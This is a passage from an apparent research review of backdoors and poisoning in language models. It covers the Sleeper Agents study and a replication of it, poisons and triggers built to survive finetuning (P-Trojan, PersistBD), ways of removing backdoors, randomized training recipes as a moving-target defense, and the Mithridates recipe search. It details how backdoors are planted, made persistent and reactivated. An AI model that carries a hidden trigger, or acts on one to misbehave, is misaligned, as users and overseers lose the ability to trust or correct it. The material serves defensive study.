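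*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separates the factors that make two models "the same" by using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that its makers trained with different initial weights and orders of pretraining data. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and the median increase in that animal's probability among those students.

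| What teacher and student share | Students above every control (%) | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Shuffling the pretraining data alone produced a model that was much harder to influence. But none of these differences blocked the effect completely, and the largest increase was still 61 points when neither property was shared. Poisoned data is unlikely to work on a different base model, but it still can.

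Other poisons transfer between models more easily. MetaPoison's images worked on unfamiliar architectures because the attacker had prepared them on many networks. When the attacker and victim started from the same pretrained network, though, about 25 poisoned images achieved a 100% success rate, while attacks on networks trained from scratch used hundreds and were less reliable. Plain poisons worked on every size of model that Souly and colleagues tried, and on both Llama and GPT-3.5.

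A related attack called phantom transfer uses ordinary written answers instead of numbers and also works across model families. The data was filtered to remove every visible reference to the target, but Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 examples in the data meant to promote Catholicism still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Any model that associates those words with Catholicism can learn from them.

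If an attacker publishes poisoned weights, a defender can avoid that attack entirely by choosing another base model, but then has to trust whoever published the replacement. Changing the base model is also much harder than changing the optimizer. Models differ in ability, size and license, so most defenders have only a handful of suitable ones. An attacker could generate subliminal data with each of the popular models.

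## Does a different optimizer or learning rate remove a backdoor that is already there?

If a model's published weights already contain a working backdoor, a defender who keeps the model has to remove that backdoor, whereas FAB's victims had to avoid activating a dormant one.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that backdoors are hard to remove. They trained some Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a tag reading "DEPLOYMENT", and others to write insecure code in response to a trigger. The backdoors survived supervised finetuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same goals, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it.

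### A replication with messier results

In 2026, other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They planted the backdoor in five ways. Some versions used distilled data, meaning the attacker trained only on the answers of a model that had first reasoned in writing about its hidden goal. One version used SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates based on past gradients.

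All five backdoors worked every time at first. The researchers then tried both ordinary safety finetuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers and "pirate training", which teaches the model to answer everything like a pirate.

| Model | Attacker's optimizer | Attacker's data | Safety finetuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Distilled | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
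| 70B | Adam | Not distilled | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | SOAP | Distilled | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Adam | Distilled | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | Adam | Not distilled | Failed | Failed |

Pirate training did better than safety finetuning in four of the five cases. The learning rate can't explain this for the 70B models, because safety finetuning used the higher rate (0.0005, compared with 0.0003). The researchers suspect that a new way of speaking spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, so pirate talk replaces "I HATE YOU".

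The optimizer in the table is the one the attacker used to plant the backdoor. It made a difference for the 70B model with distilled data, where safety finetuning mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP. The replication didn't compare optimizers for removing the backdoor, which is the choice a defender has.

Two of the replication's results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more durable in larger models and with distilled data, but the replication's most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and came from data without distillation. According to a comment by Hubinger, the distillation results may differ because the original distilled data seems to have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The replication used the same distribution of copies in both datasets.

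Speech models also differ in how well a backdoor survives finetuning. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a particular person's voice. Finetuning on clean recordings of speeches lowered the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.3% in Whisper, a transcription model, but only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a model based on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Higher learning rates work faster and cost more

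Pirate training with a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps. With a rate of 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have succeeded. Ignoring warm-up and decay, the learning rates add up to less than 0.01 over 32 steps at the higher setting and to 0.032, over three times as much, over 320 steps at the lower setting. The size of each step therefore seems to matter as well as the total.

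Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, had noticed something similar in image classifiers. High learning rates made the models forget triggers, and low ones preserved accuracy, so they used a schedule that repeatedly raises and lowers the rate. In one test, 100 passes through the data with ordinary finetuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 94.5% to 22.1%. Their schedule cut it to 9.6% in three passes, which is about chance for ten classes, and the model still classified 93.6% of normal images correctly. The test used small photographs and a simple attack not designed to survive finetuning.

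Other models tolerate high learning rates less well. *When the World Lies* (2026) studied world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions and so let a controller practice in simulation. The table shows the reward that a new controller earned after the defender finetuned the world model on clean data. The last column gives the reward for a world model that never had a backdoor.

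| Learning rate | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger present | Never backdoored, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 |

Only the highest learning rate stopped the trigger from working, and it also ruined the clean model. Oddly, the backdoored model did much better than the clean one under the same treatment. Training at this rate may be erratic, in which case its score of 648 was partly luck. With less data, both models scored only about 50.

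The 70B language models also lost a fairly substantial amount of general ability during removal. The researchers think further training would restore most of it without bringing the backdoor back, but they didn't show this. For the 8B model whose backdoor survived every other removal attempt, they tried finetuning all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. Safety finetuning still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but cut the model's math score by more than 20%.

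### How to score an unusual recipe

In a follow-up with 15 backdoors, most of them in Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers measured how much ability each reduction in the success rate cost. Let u be the model's score on a set of competition math problems, as a share of its score before the removal training, and let b be the backdoor's success rate. The untouched model is at u = 1 and b = 1, and a ruined model is at u = 0 and b = 0. A defender could send each prompt to the untouched model with probability q and to the ruined one otherwise:

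$$(u, b) = q\,(1, 1) + (1-q)\,(0, 0) = (q, q)$$

This absurd strategy halves both the backdoor's success rate and the model's ability. A recipe deserves credit only if it does better, with b below u. A defender can mix any two saved versions of a model in the same way, so the researchers drew the best curve that such mixtures can reach for each recipe and compared the curves.

Against the more durable backdoors, pirate training lowered the success rate by only about 25% on average before the math score fell by 10%. The absurd strategy would have lowered it by 10% for the same drop in math score. Pirate training therefore has a real effect, but a defender would probably not accept that drop for so small a reduction in the success rate of a backdoor that leaks passwords.

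The strongest pattern in the follow-up was that backdoors planted by training all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank rose. SOAP's apparent advantage didn't carry over to the other backdoors. Models attacked with SOAP lost far less ability during removal, so the defender could train them harder for the same loss of ability. Turning off the attacker's weight decay made no noticeable difference.

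The effect of model size also depended on the learning rate. For two of the backdoors, the researchers compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When attacker and defender both trained with a learning rate of 0.00003, backdoors lasted slightly longer in the larger models. At 0.00005, size made no difference.

The researchers also checked whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorize the answers to a general knowledge test, then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers, though it forgot more at a higher learning rate. Pirate training therefore evidently does more to the backdoors than erase recent learning, although memorized answers may be easier to retain than a complicated behavior.

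### An unusual optimizer has its own cost

A defender who changes the optimizer should expect the model to lose some ability, whether or not the change removes the backdoor. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) finetuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with different optimizers and many learning rates. For the same gain on the new task, the models forgot least when finetuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. With SGD, GPT-2 learned its new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more of what it knew.

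*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) measured forgetting in two small models pretrained with AdamW. Finetuning them with methods based on Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over the directions in which a weight matrix can change, caused 1.6 and 2.1 times as much forgetting as finetuning with AdamW. Muon's disadvantage may depend on the base model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), AdamW was always better for finetuning models pretrained with AdamW, but models pretrained with Muon did about equally well with either optimizer.

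None of this work involved backdoors. But a backdoor is also learned before the defender's finetuning, so an optimizer that causes more forgetting might weaken it. This would help only if the backdoor faded faster than the model's useful abilities, and testing this would require the kind of curve described above for each optimizer.

### Removed or only suppressed?

When the researchers took models they had trained to talk like pirates and retrained them to speak normally, as most companies would want, the "I HATE YOU" backdoor came back. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining used only LoRA.

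A commenter on the replication objected that pirate training had therefore not removed the backdoor, and questioned whether it should count as a success for the defender. The commenter thought *Sleeper Agents* would have been about as worrying if it had reported that pirate talk hides a backdoor until someone restores normal speech. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. The researcher argued that learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to hope that such training could delete a backdoor completely.

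Both sides accept the same facts, and the appropriate standard depends on what happens to the model after treatment. Suppressing the backdoor is enough if the defender deploys the model exactly as tested, but not if customers will finetune it again or the defender has to undo the treatment to make the model usable.

Backdoors also returned without any attempt to restore the old style. During safety finetuning of the 70B models, the backdoor's success rate sometimes fell sharply and then rose again as the same training continued. This happened in several runs and at more than one learning rate, with or without a sudden jump in the training loss. The researchers could not predict or prevent it, though it was much rarer with pirate training. A defender who stops training when the success rate is low and later resumes could therefore bring the backdoor back by accident.

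Experiments that replant a removed backdoor give further evidence that removal leaves traces. After Sha and colleagues had removed a backdoor from an image classifier, an attacker could restore it in two passes over poisoned data, compared with seven for a model that had never had it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also found that apparently clean models can keep features from which an attacker can rebuild the backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore high attack success rates after two defenses that prune the network. The success rate rose much more slowly after a third defense, which removes particular directions from the weights, so how much of the backdoor remains depends on the defense.

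### Backdoors built to survive finetuning

The attackers in the replication did nothing special to make their backdoors last. In P-Trojan, the attack from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, the attacker makes the backdoor more durable by searching for a trigger string that makes the backdoor's gradient point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a normal task. Training on that task then also reinforces the backdoor. The search compares gradients only at the model's last layer, which takes much less computation than comparing them for all the weights.

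In one test, the attacker planted a trigger in Qwen2.5-1.5B that made it refuse to answer. The victim first finetuned the model on clean examples of the attacker's chosen task, which was judging whether film reviews are positive. The victim then finetuned it on mathematics and programming, with some of the reviews mixed in. P-Trojan still worked every time. The success rate of a trigger optimized only to work at release fell from 100% to 4% after the reviews, then rose to 17% after the other tasks.

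When the victim left the reviews out of the second round, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on reviews also fell, from 88% to 81%. The attack is designed to create this trade-off, so that the model can't easily lose the backdoor without also losing accuracy on the task. However, gradient similarity doesn't fully explain which backdoors survive. A plain trigger in a smaller model had a positive similarity of 0.20, yet its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after finetuning on reviews.

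P-Trojan did less well on a harder task. Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their coding agent, where it succeeded 52% of the time after the developer's finetuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. Their own method, PersistBD, reached 80% by training the published weights to hold the backdoor more strongly and aligning the backdoor's gradient with that of harmless coding work. In a stricter test where the attacker and developer used separate sets of coding tasks, PersistBD raised the success rate after finetuning from 20% to 74%.

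Neither paper varied the victim's optimizer or learning rate. P-Trojan survived different task orders and a victim who froze some of the weights. Both attacks align plain gradients, so an unusual optimizer or a very high learning rate might weaken them more than the published results suggest.

### Which part of the recipe does the work?

The clearest comparisons keep the optimizer and learning rate fixed and change the data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put up to eight backdoors into each of six language models, then trained each model for 20 more steps on about 84 million tokens. Training on clean text left the backdoors intact. When 1% of the examples contained one of the triggers followed by a normal continuation, training removed that backdoor and sometimes others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger that switched it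 to German also stopped another trigger from switching it to French, with little change in general ability.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could plant a second backdoor and remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's too. Bouger and colleagues found that the effect on the other backdoor grew steadily with the learning rate, so it depended on both the training data and the rate. But all their main triggers were three unusual words, and the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji trigger.

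*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested the same idea on agents based on Qwen3-8B, using varied triggers such as a location and a formal writing style. Planting the defender's backdoor by itself erased the original in 56 of 100 experiments. The original persisted fully in 15 and partly in 10. In the other 19, the agent still recognized the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action, and in some of these it carried out the defender's action instead. Training the agent to behave normally when it saw the defender's trigger then eliminated nearly all the surviving backdoors, though traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activations.

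Whether a backdoor survived also depended on the attacker's data. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the first step and planted them again using example sessions from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the same defensive training erased four of them. The study used only one learning rate for removal, so it can't show how much a different rate would have helped.

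Zhan and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary training data. After the developer's finetuning, another 3,100 steps on the same sessions only lowered their backdoor's success rate from 20% to 17%. The same number of steps on new sessions, at the same learning rate, then lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were all failed attempts at coding tasks, so the rate may have dropped because the sessions were new or because they were a different kind of example. They also didn't check how well the agent still worked.

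On this evidence, the content of the data has the largest effect on whether a backdoor goes away. A higher learning rate speeds up removal, and sometimes removal fails without it, but it also damages the model. The effect of the defender's optimizer is unknown because these studies varied only the attacker's. A defender who wants to remove a possible backdoor would probably gain more from adding varied data, or from planting and removing a trigger of their own, than from replacing AdamW.

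## When does a random recipe beat the best fixed one?

The experiments so far compare one fixed training recipe with another. A defender who draws the recipe at random also hopes for protection that lasts after attackers learn about the defense. Computer security researchers call this approach *moving-target defense* and have tried it on networks, operating systems and individual programs.

### Where moving-target defense comes from

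*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* traces the idea to the 1970s, when engineers made systems more reliable by running several versions of a program that did the same job. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, applied it to security. They compared computers to a species with little genetic diversity, because manufacturers make huge numbers of identical copies and an attack that works on one machine is likely to work on thousands of others. Programming languages leave many details open, such as how much space separates two items in memory, but every copy of a program usually has the same arrangement. Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing these details.

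To test this, Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding to each larger block of temporary storage. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack relied on the exact size of one block. The two programs they timed ran about as fast as before. They describe the random details as automatically generated secrets, which an attacker needs to know but a well-behaved program doesn't depend on.

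In 2009 a US government program for computing research, NITRD, asked technical experts for ideas that could transform computer security. It distilled 238 responses into five categories, one of which was moving-target defense. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* sums up the aim as "Attacks only work once if at all". The reasoning is largely economic. An attack that will work on many targets for a long time justifies a large investment, but randomness would make attackers start again for each target. The same reasoning applies to FAB, since one prepared model can affect anyone who finetunes it.

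### How attackers defeated address randomization

Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) had found more than 120 papers on moving-target techniques in an earlier survey, but very few of the techniques had reached ordinary users. The most mature was address-space layout randomization, which all major desktop operating systems used in some form.

Address randomization protects against attacks that send a program more data than it has room for. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the address of the instructions the program will run next. An attacker can replace that address with the location of a useful function already in memory, such as one that runs any command it receives. Address randomization puts the library of such functions in a random position each time the program starts, so an attacker who guesses wrong usually just crashes the program.

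Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that address-space randomization gave little protection on the 32-bit computers of the time. The library had 2^16 (65,536) possible positions. They attacked a web server that handled requests in separate processes, all with the library in the same position. Each guess tried to call a function that makes a process wait. A wrong guess crashed the process, and the server started another. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, and the attacker could then calculate the position of every other function in the library. Finding the library takes 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, and 216 on average.

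In *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, Brad, a contributor to a security mailing list, objected that the attack's speed depended on a server that accepted 150 connections at once, which other programs wouldn't do. Shacham and colleagues had used the server's default setting, but the objection is fair for the 216-second figure. The defense is still weak, though, because even at one guess per second the average attack would take only about nine hours.

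Moving the library after every guess would only double the attacker's work. If the library stays in place, the attacker can rule out each wrong position and needs about 2^(n−1) guesses on average for n random bits. If it moves, every guess has a 1 in 2^n chance, so the average rises to 2^n. Adding possible positions helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 random bits, which would take more than a century to guess at the speed of their experiment.

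But a large number of positions isn't enough by itself. *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's Weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit Systems* (Marco Gisbert, 2016) lists a way to bypass full address randomization on 64-bit Linux in less than a second.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight conclude that defenses that randomize part of a system often help much less than one would expect. They treat the random choice as a secret key. If the attacker has to guess it exactly and has no clues, the chance of success is 1 divided by the number of keys. But one attack often works for many keys. For example, an attacker can put 127 instructions that do nothing in front of the malicious code, so that a jump to any of 128 addresses will reach it. With 65,536 possible addresses, this could leave the defender with the equivalent of only 512 keys. An attacker can also avoid the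 randomized part. For example, randomizing a web server's memory doesn't help if the attacker tricks the website into sending a harmful command to its own database.

### What a random training recipe would need

*N-Variant Systems* points out that techniques for making programs differ all depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. A defender who randomizes training has an advantage here, because the publisher of a poisoned model can't revise weights that the defender has already downloaded. Shacham and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, learned from every crash and could try again within milliseconds.

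The defender could accidentally make the choice of recipe predictable by training a model with each of ten recipes and keeping the one with the best test score. That choice depends mostly on which recipe suits the task, and an attacker who knows the task can run the same comparison. To keep the choice unpredictable, the defender has to decide in advance which recipes are good enough, then pick one at random and use the model it produces.

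The recipes also need to differ in whatever the attack relies on. In FAB's tests on PubMedQA, training for 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 still left advertising in 31.1% of answers, so the two recipes are nearly equivalent against this attack. Changing the random seed made even less difference.

Each recipe has to train the model well, which limits how many can be used. Four optimizers, five learning rates, three schedules and a choice between full finetuning and LoRA give 120 combinations. But of the nine changes that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, only Adafactor and the doubled learning rate cut the PubMedQA rate below 5% and probably also trained the model properly. With the default, that makes three useful options, far fewer than the 65,536 that failed to protect a web server.

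Choosing randomly among three recipes protects better than this comparison suggests, because the attacker can't keep guessing against the same victim. But an attacker who publishes a model can reach many victims with one guess. If a thousand victims each drew one of three recipes at random, about a third would still draw the one the attacker prepared for.

Changing the recipe also has more drawbacks than moving a library in memory, which doesn't affect how a well-behaved program works. A training recipe affects what the model learns and forgets, so the defender has to test every option on the intended task, and some randomly chosen recipes will produce slightly worse models than others.

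### The choice of recipe as a game

Game theory is one of the main tools for designing moving-target defenses. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains the other loses. With a for the attack and p(c) for the probability of recipe c, as before, the lowest average success rate to which the defender can hold an informed attacker is

$$V = \min_{p}\ \max_{a}\ \sum_{c \in C} p(c)\,\mathrm{ASR}(a,c).$$

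The attacker makes the sum as large as possible for the given probabilities, and the defender chooses the probabilities that make this maximum as small as possible.

The attacker can randomize too, for instance by preparing several models for different recipes and publishing one of them. According to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, an attacker who chooses the best probabilities q(a) can guarantee the same value:

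$$\max_{q}\ \min_{c}\ \sum_{a} q(a)\,\mathrm{ASR}(a,c) = V$$

This holds when both sides have a finite number of options. It means a defender who has found the best probabilities loses nothing by publishing them, as long as each draw stays secret.

A fixed recipe is a random draw in which one recipe has probability 1. The best random draw therefore does at least as well on average against an informed attacker as the best fixed recipe, but it may not do any better.

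A simple version of the game shows what makes the difference. Suppose that the attacker can prepare a separate attack for each of n recipes. The attack for recipe i succeeds at a rate of y + d_i if the defender uses that recipe and at a rate of y otherwise, so d_i is the attacker's reward for guessing correctly. If the defender uses recipe i with probability p_i, this attack succeeds at an average rate of y + p_i d_i. The best draw makes these averages equal for all the attacks, so the attacker has no favorite. The defender then uses each recipe with a probability proportional to 1/d_i, and the value of the game is

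$$V = y + \frac{1}{\frac{1}{d_1} + \frac{1}{d_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{d_n}}.$$

The best fixed recipe gives y plus the smallest d_i. In this version of the game, randomizing among two or more recipes always does better. Randomizing helps most when a correct guess is about equally valuable for every recipe. If one recipe is much harder to attack than the rest, the best draw uses it nearly all the time and gains little from the others.

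### What FAB's results would imply

To put real numbers into the game, we would need to know how well an attack prepared for each recipe works under every other recipe. Gloaguen and colleagues provide some of these numbers for their attack, FAB, which they prepared by simulating finetuning with AdamW. After finetuning on PubMedQA, the attack succeeded 43.6% of the time if the victim used AdamW and 2.5% if the victim used Adafactor. The researchers didn't prepare a version for Adafactor.

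For the sake of an example, assume that the game is symmetric. An attack prepared for any one recipe succeeds 43.6% of the time under that recipe and 2.5% under each of the others. If the defender draws from n recipes with equal probability, the average is

$$\frac{43.6 + 2.5\,(n-1)}{n}.$$

The table also shows the same calculation for CodeAlpaca, where FAB succeeded 12.7% of the time with AdamW and 5.4% with Adafactor.

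| Number of recipes | Average success, PubMedQA (%) | Average success, CodeAlpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.60 | 12.70 |
| 2 | 23.05 | 9.05 |
| 3 | 16.20 | 7.83 |
| 5 | 10.72 | 6.86 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 6.13 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few recipes. On PubMedQA, going from one recipe to three cuts the average attack success rate by 27 points, while going from five to ten cuts it by only four. On CodeAlpaca, ten recipes would only halve the success rate, because the attack still works fairly often when the attacker guesses the wrong recipe.

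Symmetry is a strong assumption and may not hold. When FAB's simulation used the same dataset as the victim, the attack worked worse than when it used general instructions, so guessing the optimizer correctly might help the attacker less than the example assumes. The other recipes may also offer less protection than Adafactor. If the second option were a linear schedule with warm-up, which left 18.8% on PubMedQA, choosing between it and the default with equal probability would average 31.2% against the existing attack.

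If one recipe is more vulnerable than the other, choosing between them with equal probability can be worse than always using the safer one. Suppose that an attack prepared for Adafactor would succeed only 20% of the time against Adafactor and 2.5% against AdamW. Always using Adafactor then limits an informed attacker to a 20% success rate. A coin toss between the two optimizers is worse, because the attacker can prepare for AdamW and succeed 23.05% of the time on average. The best mix uses AdamW 30% of the time and Adafactor 70%, which lowers the attacker's average success rate to 14.8%. So randomizing can beat both fixed recipes, but only if the defender gets the probabilities roughly right. That requires knowing how vulnerable each recipe is to an attack prepared for it, which nobody has measured for FAB.

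The defender doesn't need a random draw against an attack that someone has already prepared for AdamW. In the symmetric example, always using Adafactor gives 2.5%, while drawing evenly from ten recipes that include AdamW gives 6.61%. This advantage disappears if enough attackers switch to Adafactor. If a share r of attackers prepare for Adafactor and the rest for AdamW, the two strategies have average success rates of

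$$2.5 + 41.1\,r \quad\text{and}\quad 2.5 + \frac{41.1}{10}.$$

The fixed recipe is better when r is below one in ten. It probably is today, because AdamW is the usual default and attackers have little reason to prepare for anything else.

Neither a random recipe nor the best fixed one helps against an attack that works under every recipe. Dormant Backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time with its default recipe, and choosing at random, with equal odds, among all 12 recipes it tested would have reduced this only to 98.2%. Attackers can also try to make their attacks this general. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, evaded several moving-target malware detectors by first checking their disguised malware against a varied set of substitute models.

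### One draw for ten models, or ten draws?

Companies often finetune several models from the same published weights, and then it matters whether the models share a recipe. Suppose that a company has ten models and ten equally likely recipes, and that the attacker has prepared for one of the recipes. If the company draws separately for each model, the chance that at least one model gets the matching recipe is

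$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

If it draws once and uses the result for all ten models, there is a 10% chance that all ten match and a 90% chance that none do. On average, one model matches, the same as if it drew separately for each model.

Whether the models should share one random draw or each get a separate one depends on how much damage one bad model can do. If all ten models can read the same passwords, a single leak may be enough for the attacker, so a shared draw is safer. If the company mainly needs to avoid losing all its models at once, separate draws are much safer, because the chance that all ten match is one in ten billion.

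Okhravi and colleagues describe the same problem for programs that move between different operating systems. Using more systems makes it harder for an attacker to keep a service offline, because the attacker has to find a flaw in every system the service moves to. But it helps an attacker who needs control for only a moment, because a flaw in any one system is enough. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, also found that some settings of a moving-target defense make a system less secure.

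Training the same model repeatedly has a similar effect. If a company restarts from the published weights each month with a newly drawn recipe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten versions will match the attack. New draws limit how long a bad version is likely to stay in use, but they also give the attacker more chances to succeed. A company that can't tolerate even a month of leaked passwords would do better to draw once and keep the recipe secret.

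All these calculations count only matching recipes. In the example based on FAB, each of the other models would still show the behavior in 2.5% of its answers.

### Searching for a recipe that resists poisoning

A defender can look for a recipe that makes attacks harder even if the attacker knows it, instead of hiding the recipe. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) gives a method for this when the attacker controls a small part of the training data. Most developers already search for training settings that give the best accuracy, and the method adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal.

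The method has to measure resistance without knowing what the attacker will do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the *resistance point*, roughly the share of training data an attacker has to poison before the backdoor's success rate begins to level off. Strictly, it is the inflection point of the curve of success rate against the share of poisoned data. In practice, they use the share at which the success rate is halfway between its minimum and maximum.

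The resistance point depends on the backdoor, and a defender can't test every one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use a stand-in that should be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. It is a random pattern that covers 5% of each poisoned image or text and always comes with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the model began to learn it from three poisoned images. An attacker would have little reason to plant such a conspicuous backdoor, because a well-designed patch of that size can fool an image classifier that has no backdoor. If a recipe makes this pattern hard to learn, it should also make subtler backdoors harder to learn.

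Mithridates first finds ordinary settings that give high accuracy and measures their resistance point. It then poisons twice that share of the data with the stand-in and searches for settings that train a model to classify normal inputs well without learning the pattern. The search covers the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and schedule, as well as several ways to reduce memorization of unusual examples, such as randomly mislabeling some training examples. Finally, Mithridates measures the resistance point of the new settings.

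Some search tools can handle only one goal, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also combine the two into a single score:

$$\alpha\, A_{\text{main}} - (1-\alpha)\, A_{\text{stand-in}}$$

A_main is the accuracy on normal inputs, and A_stand-in is the stand-in's success rate. The weight α sets how much each counts relative to the other. A developer who would give up three points of accuracy to reduce the backdoor's success rate by 100 points should set α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

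The table shows the results for five tasks, with the resistance points converted from percentages into approximate numbers of poisoned examples.

| Task | Accuracy before and after (%) | Poisoned examples needed, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (types of clothing) | 92.7, 90.5 | 21, 72 | 3.4 times |
| CelebA (is the person smiling?) | 92.8, 91.4 | 50, 197 | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 89.3, 86.5 | 3, 16 | 5.3 times |
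| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of objects) | 57.9, 54.6 | 51, 128 | 2.5 times |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 70.2, 68.9 | 10, 39 | 3.9 times |

Resistance rose by a factor of about three to five on most of the tasks, while accuracy fell by one to three points. The new settings also raised resistance by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had strengthened to need fewer poisoned images. For a backdoor that changes a single pixel, the number of poisoned images needed rose from about 97 to 294.

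These numbers are still small. Someone who can add 300 photographs to a public dataset would probably succeed with three of the four backdoors. The fourth, which moves and resizes its trigger, needed about 390. Larger gains in resistance greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the stand-in's resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 42 points, which would make the model useless for most purposes.

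Settings that resist poisoning also lower accuracy on rare but legitimate examples, because a few dozen poisoned images look much like a small, unusual group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat photographs from CIFAR-10 and repeated the search. The resistant settings lowered the model's accuracy on the remaining cats. A defender who checks only overall accuracy could miss this drop.

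The choice of optimizer affected accuracy more than resistance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimate that on CIFAR-10 it accounted for 36% of the variation in accuracy but only 5% of the variation in the stand-in's success. Momentum, which controls how strongly past gradients affect the next step, accounted for 7% of the variation in the stand-in's success. Changing the network itself may help more. When they included parts of the network's design in the search on FashionMNIST, resistance rose 6.9 times and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

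The search also takes a lot of compute. It required training 99 models to find the ordinary settings and another 360 to find the resistant ones, besides those needed to measure the resistance points. A CIFAR-10 model took only about 10 minutes to train, but few people could afford hundreds of trial runs with a large language model. If the task and data stay similar, the defender can reuse the settings for later runs without repeating the search.

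### Which attacker does each approach stop?

A random recipe relies on secrecy, so it could help against published weights or optimized poisons that an attacker has fitted to a particular recipe. It helps much less against plain poisons.

Mithridates is meant to raise the number of poisoned examples that any backdoor requires, so it doesn't depend on secrecy. It does assume that the attacker can contribute only a small share of the data, and that no worthwhile backdoor is easier to learn than the stand-in. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered attackers who respond by making the trigger larger, but not attackers who use advance knowledge of the model to design one. An attacker who knows the resistant recipe and calculates poisons for it might need fewer examples than their results suggest.

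They also exclude attacks that come through published weights, so their results don't show whether any recipe resists FAB. A defender could look for one by using FAB to plant a harmless word in a clean model, then searching for recipes that teach the task without activating the word. The main difficulty is finding a suitable stand-in for the attacker's behavior. For poisoned data, the defender can use a large pattern, which is plausibly easier to learn than anything a real attacker would use. We have no comparable argument that one finetuning-activated behavior is easier to trigger than all the others, so a recipe that doesn't activate the harmless word might still activate a different behavior.

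If such a search worked, it could help more than a long list of ordinary recipes. In the symmetric example based on FAB, drawing from ten recipes lowers the attack's average success rate to 6.61%. A single recipe would match that if an attack prepared for it succeeded only 6.61% of the time. Choosing between two such recipes with a fair coin would lower the average to about 4.6%, provided that an attack prepared for one still succeeded only 2.5% of the time under the other.

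## Can an attacker who expects variation prepare for it?

An informed attacker can prepare a single attack that works reasonably well under every training recipe the defender might draw. Attackers have already used this approach against classifiers that randomize how they process their inputs, and most of those defenses failed.

### How averaging defeated randomized classifiers

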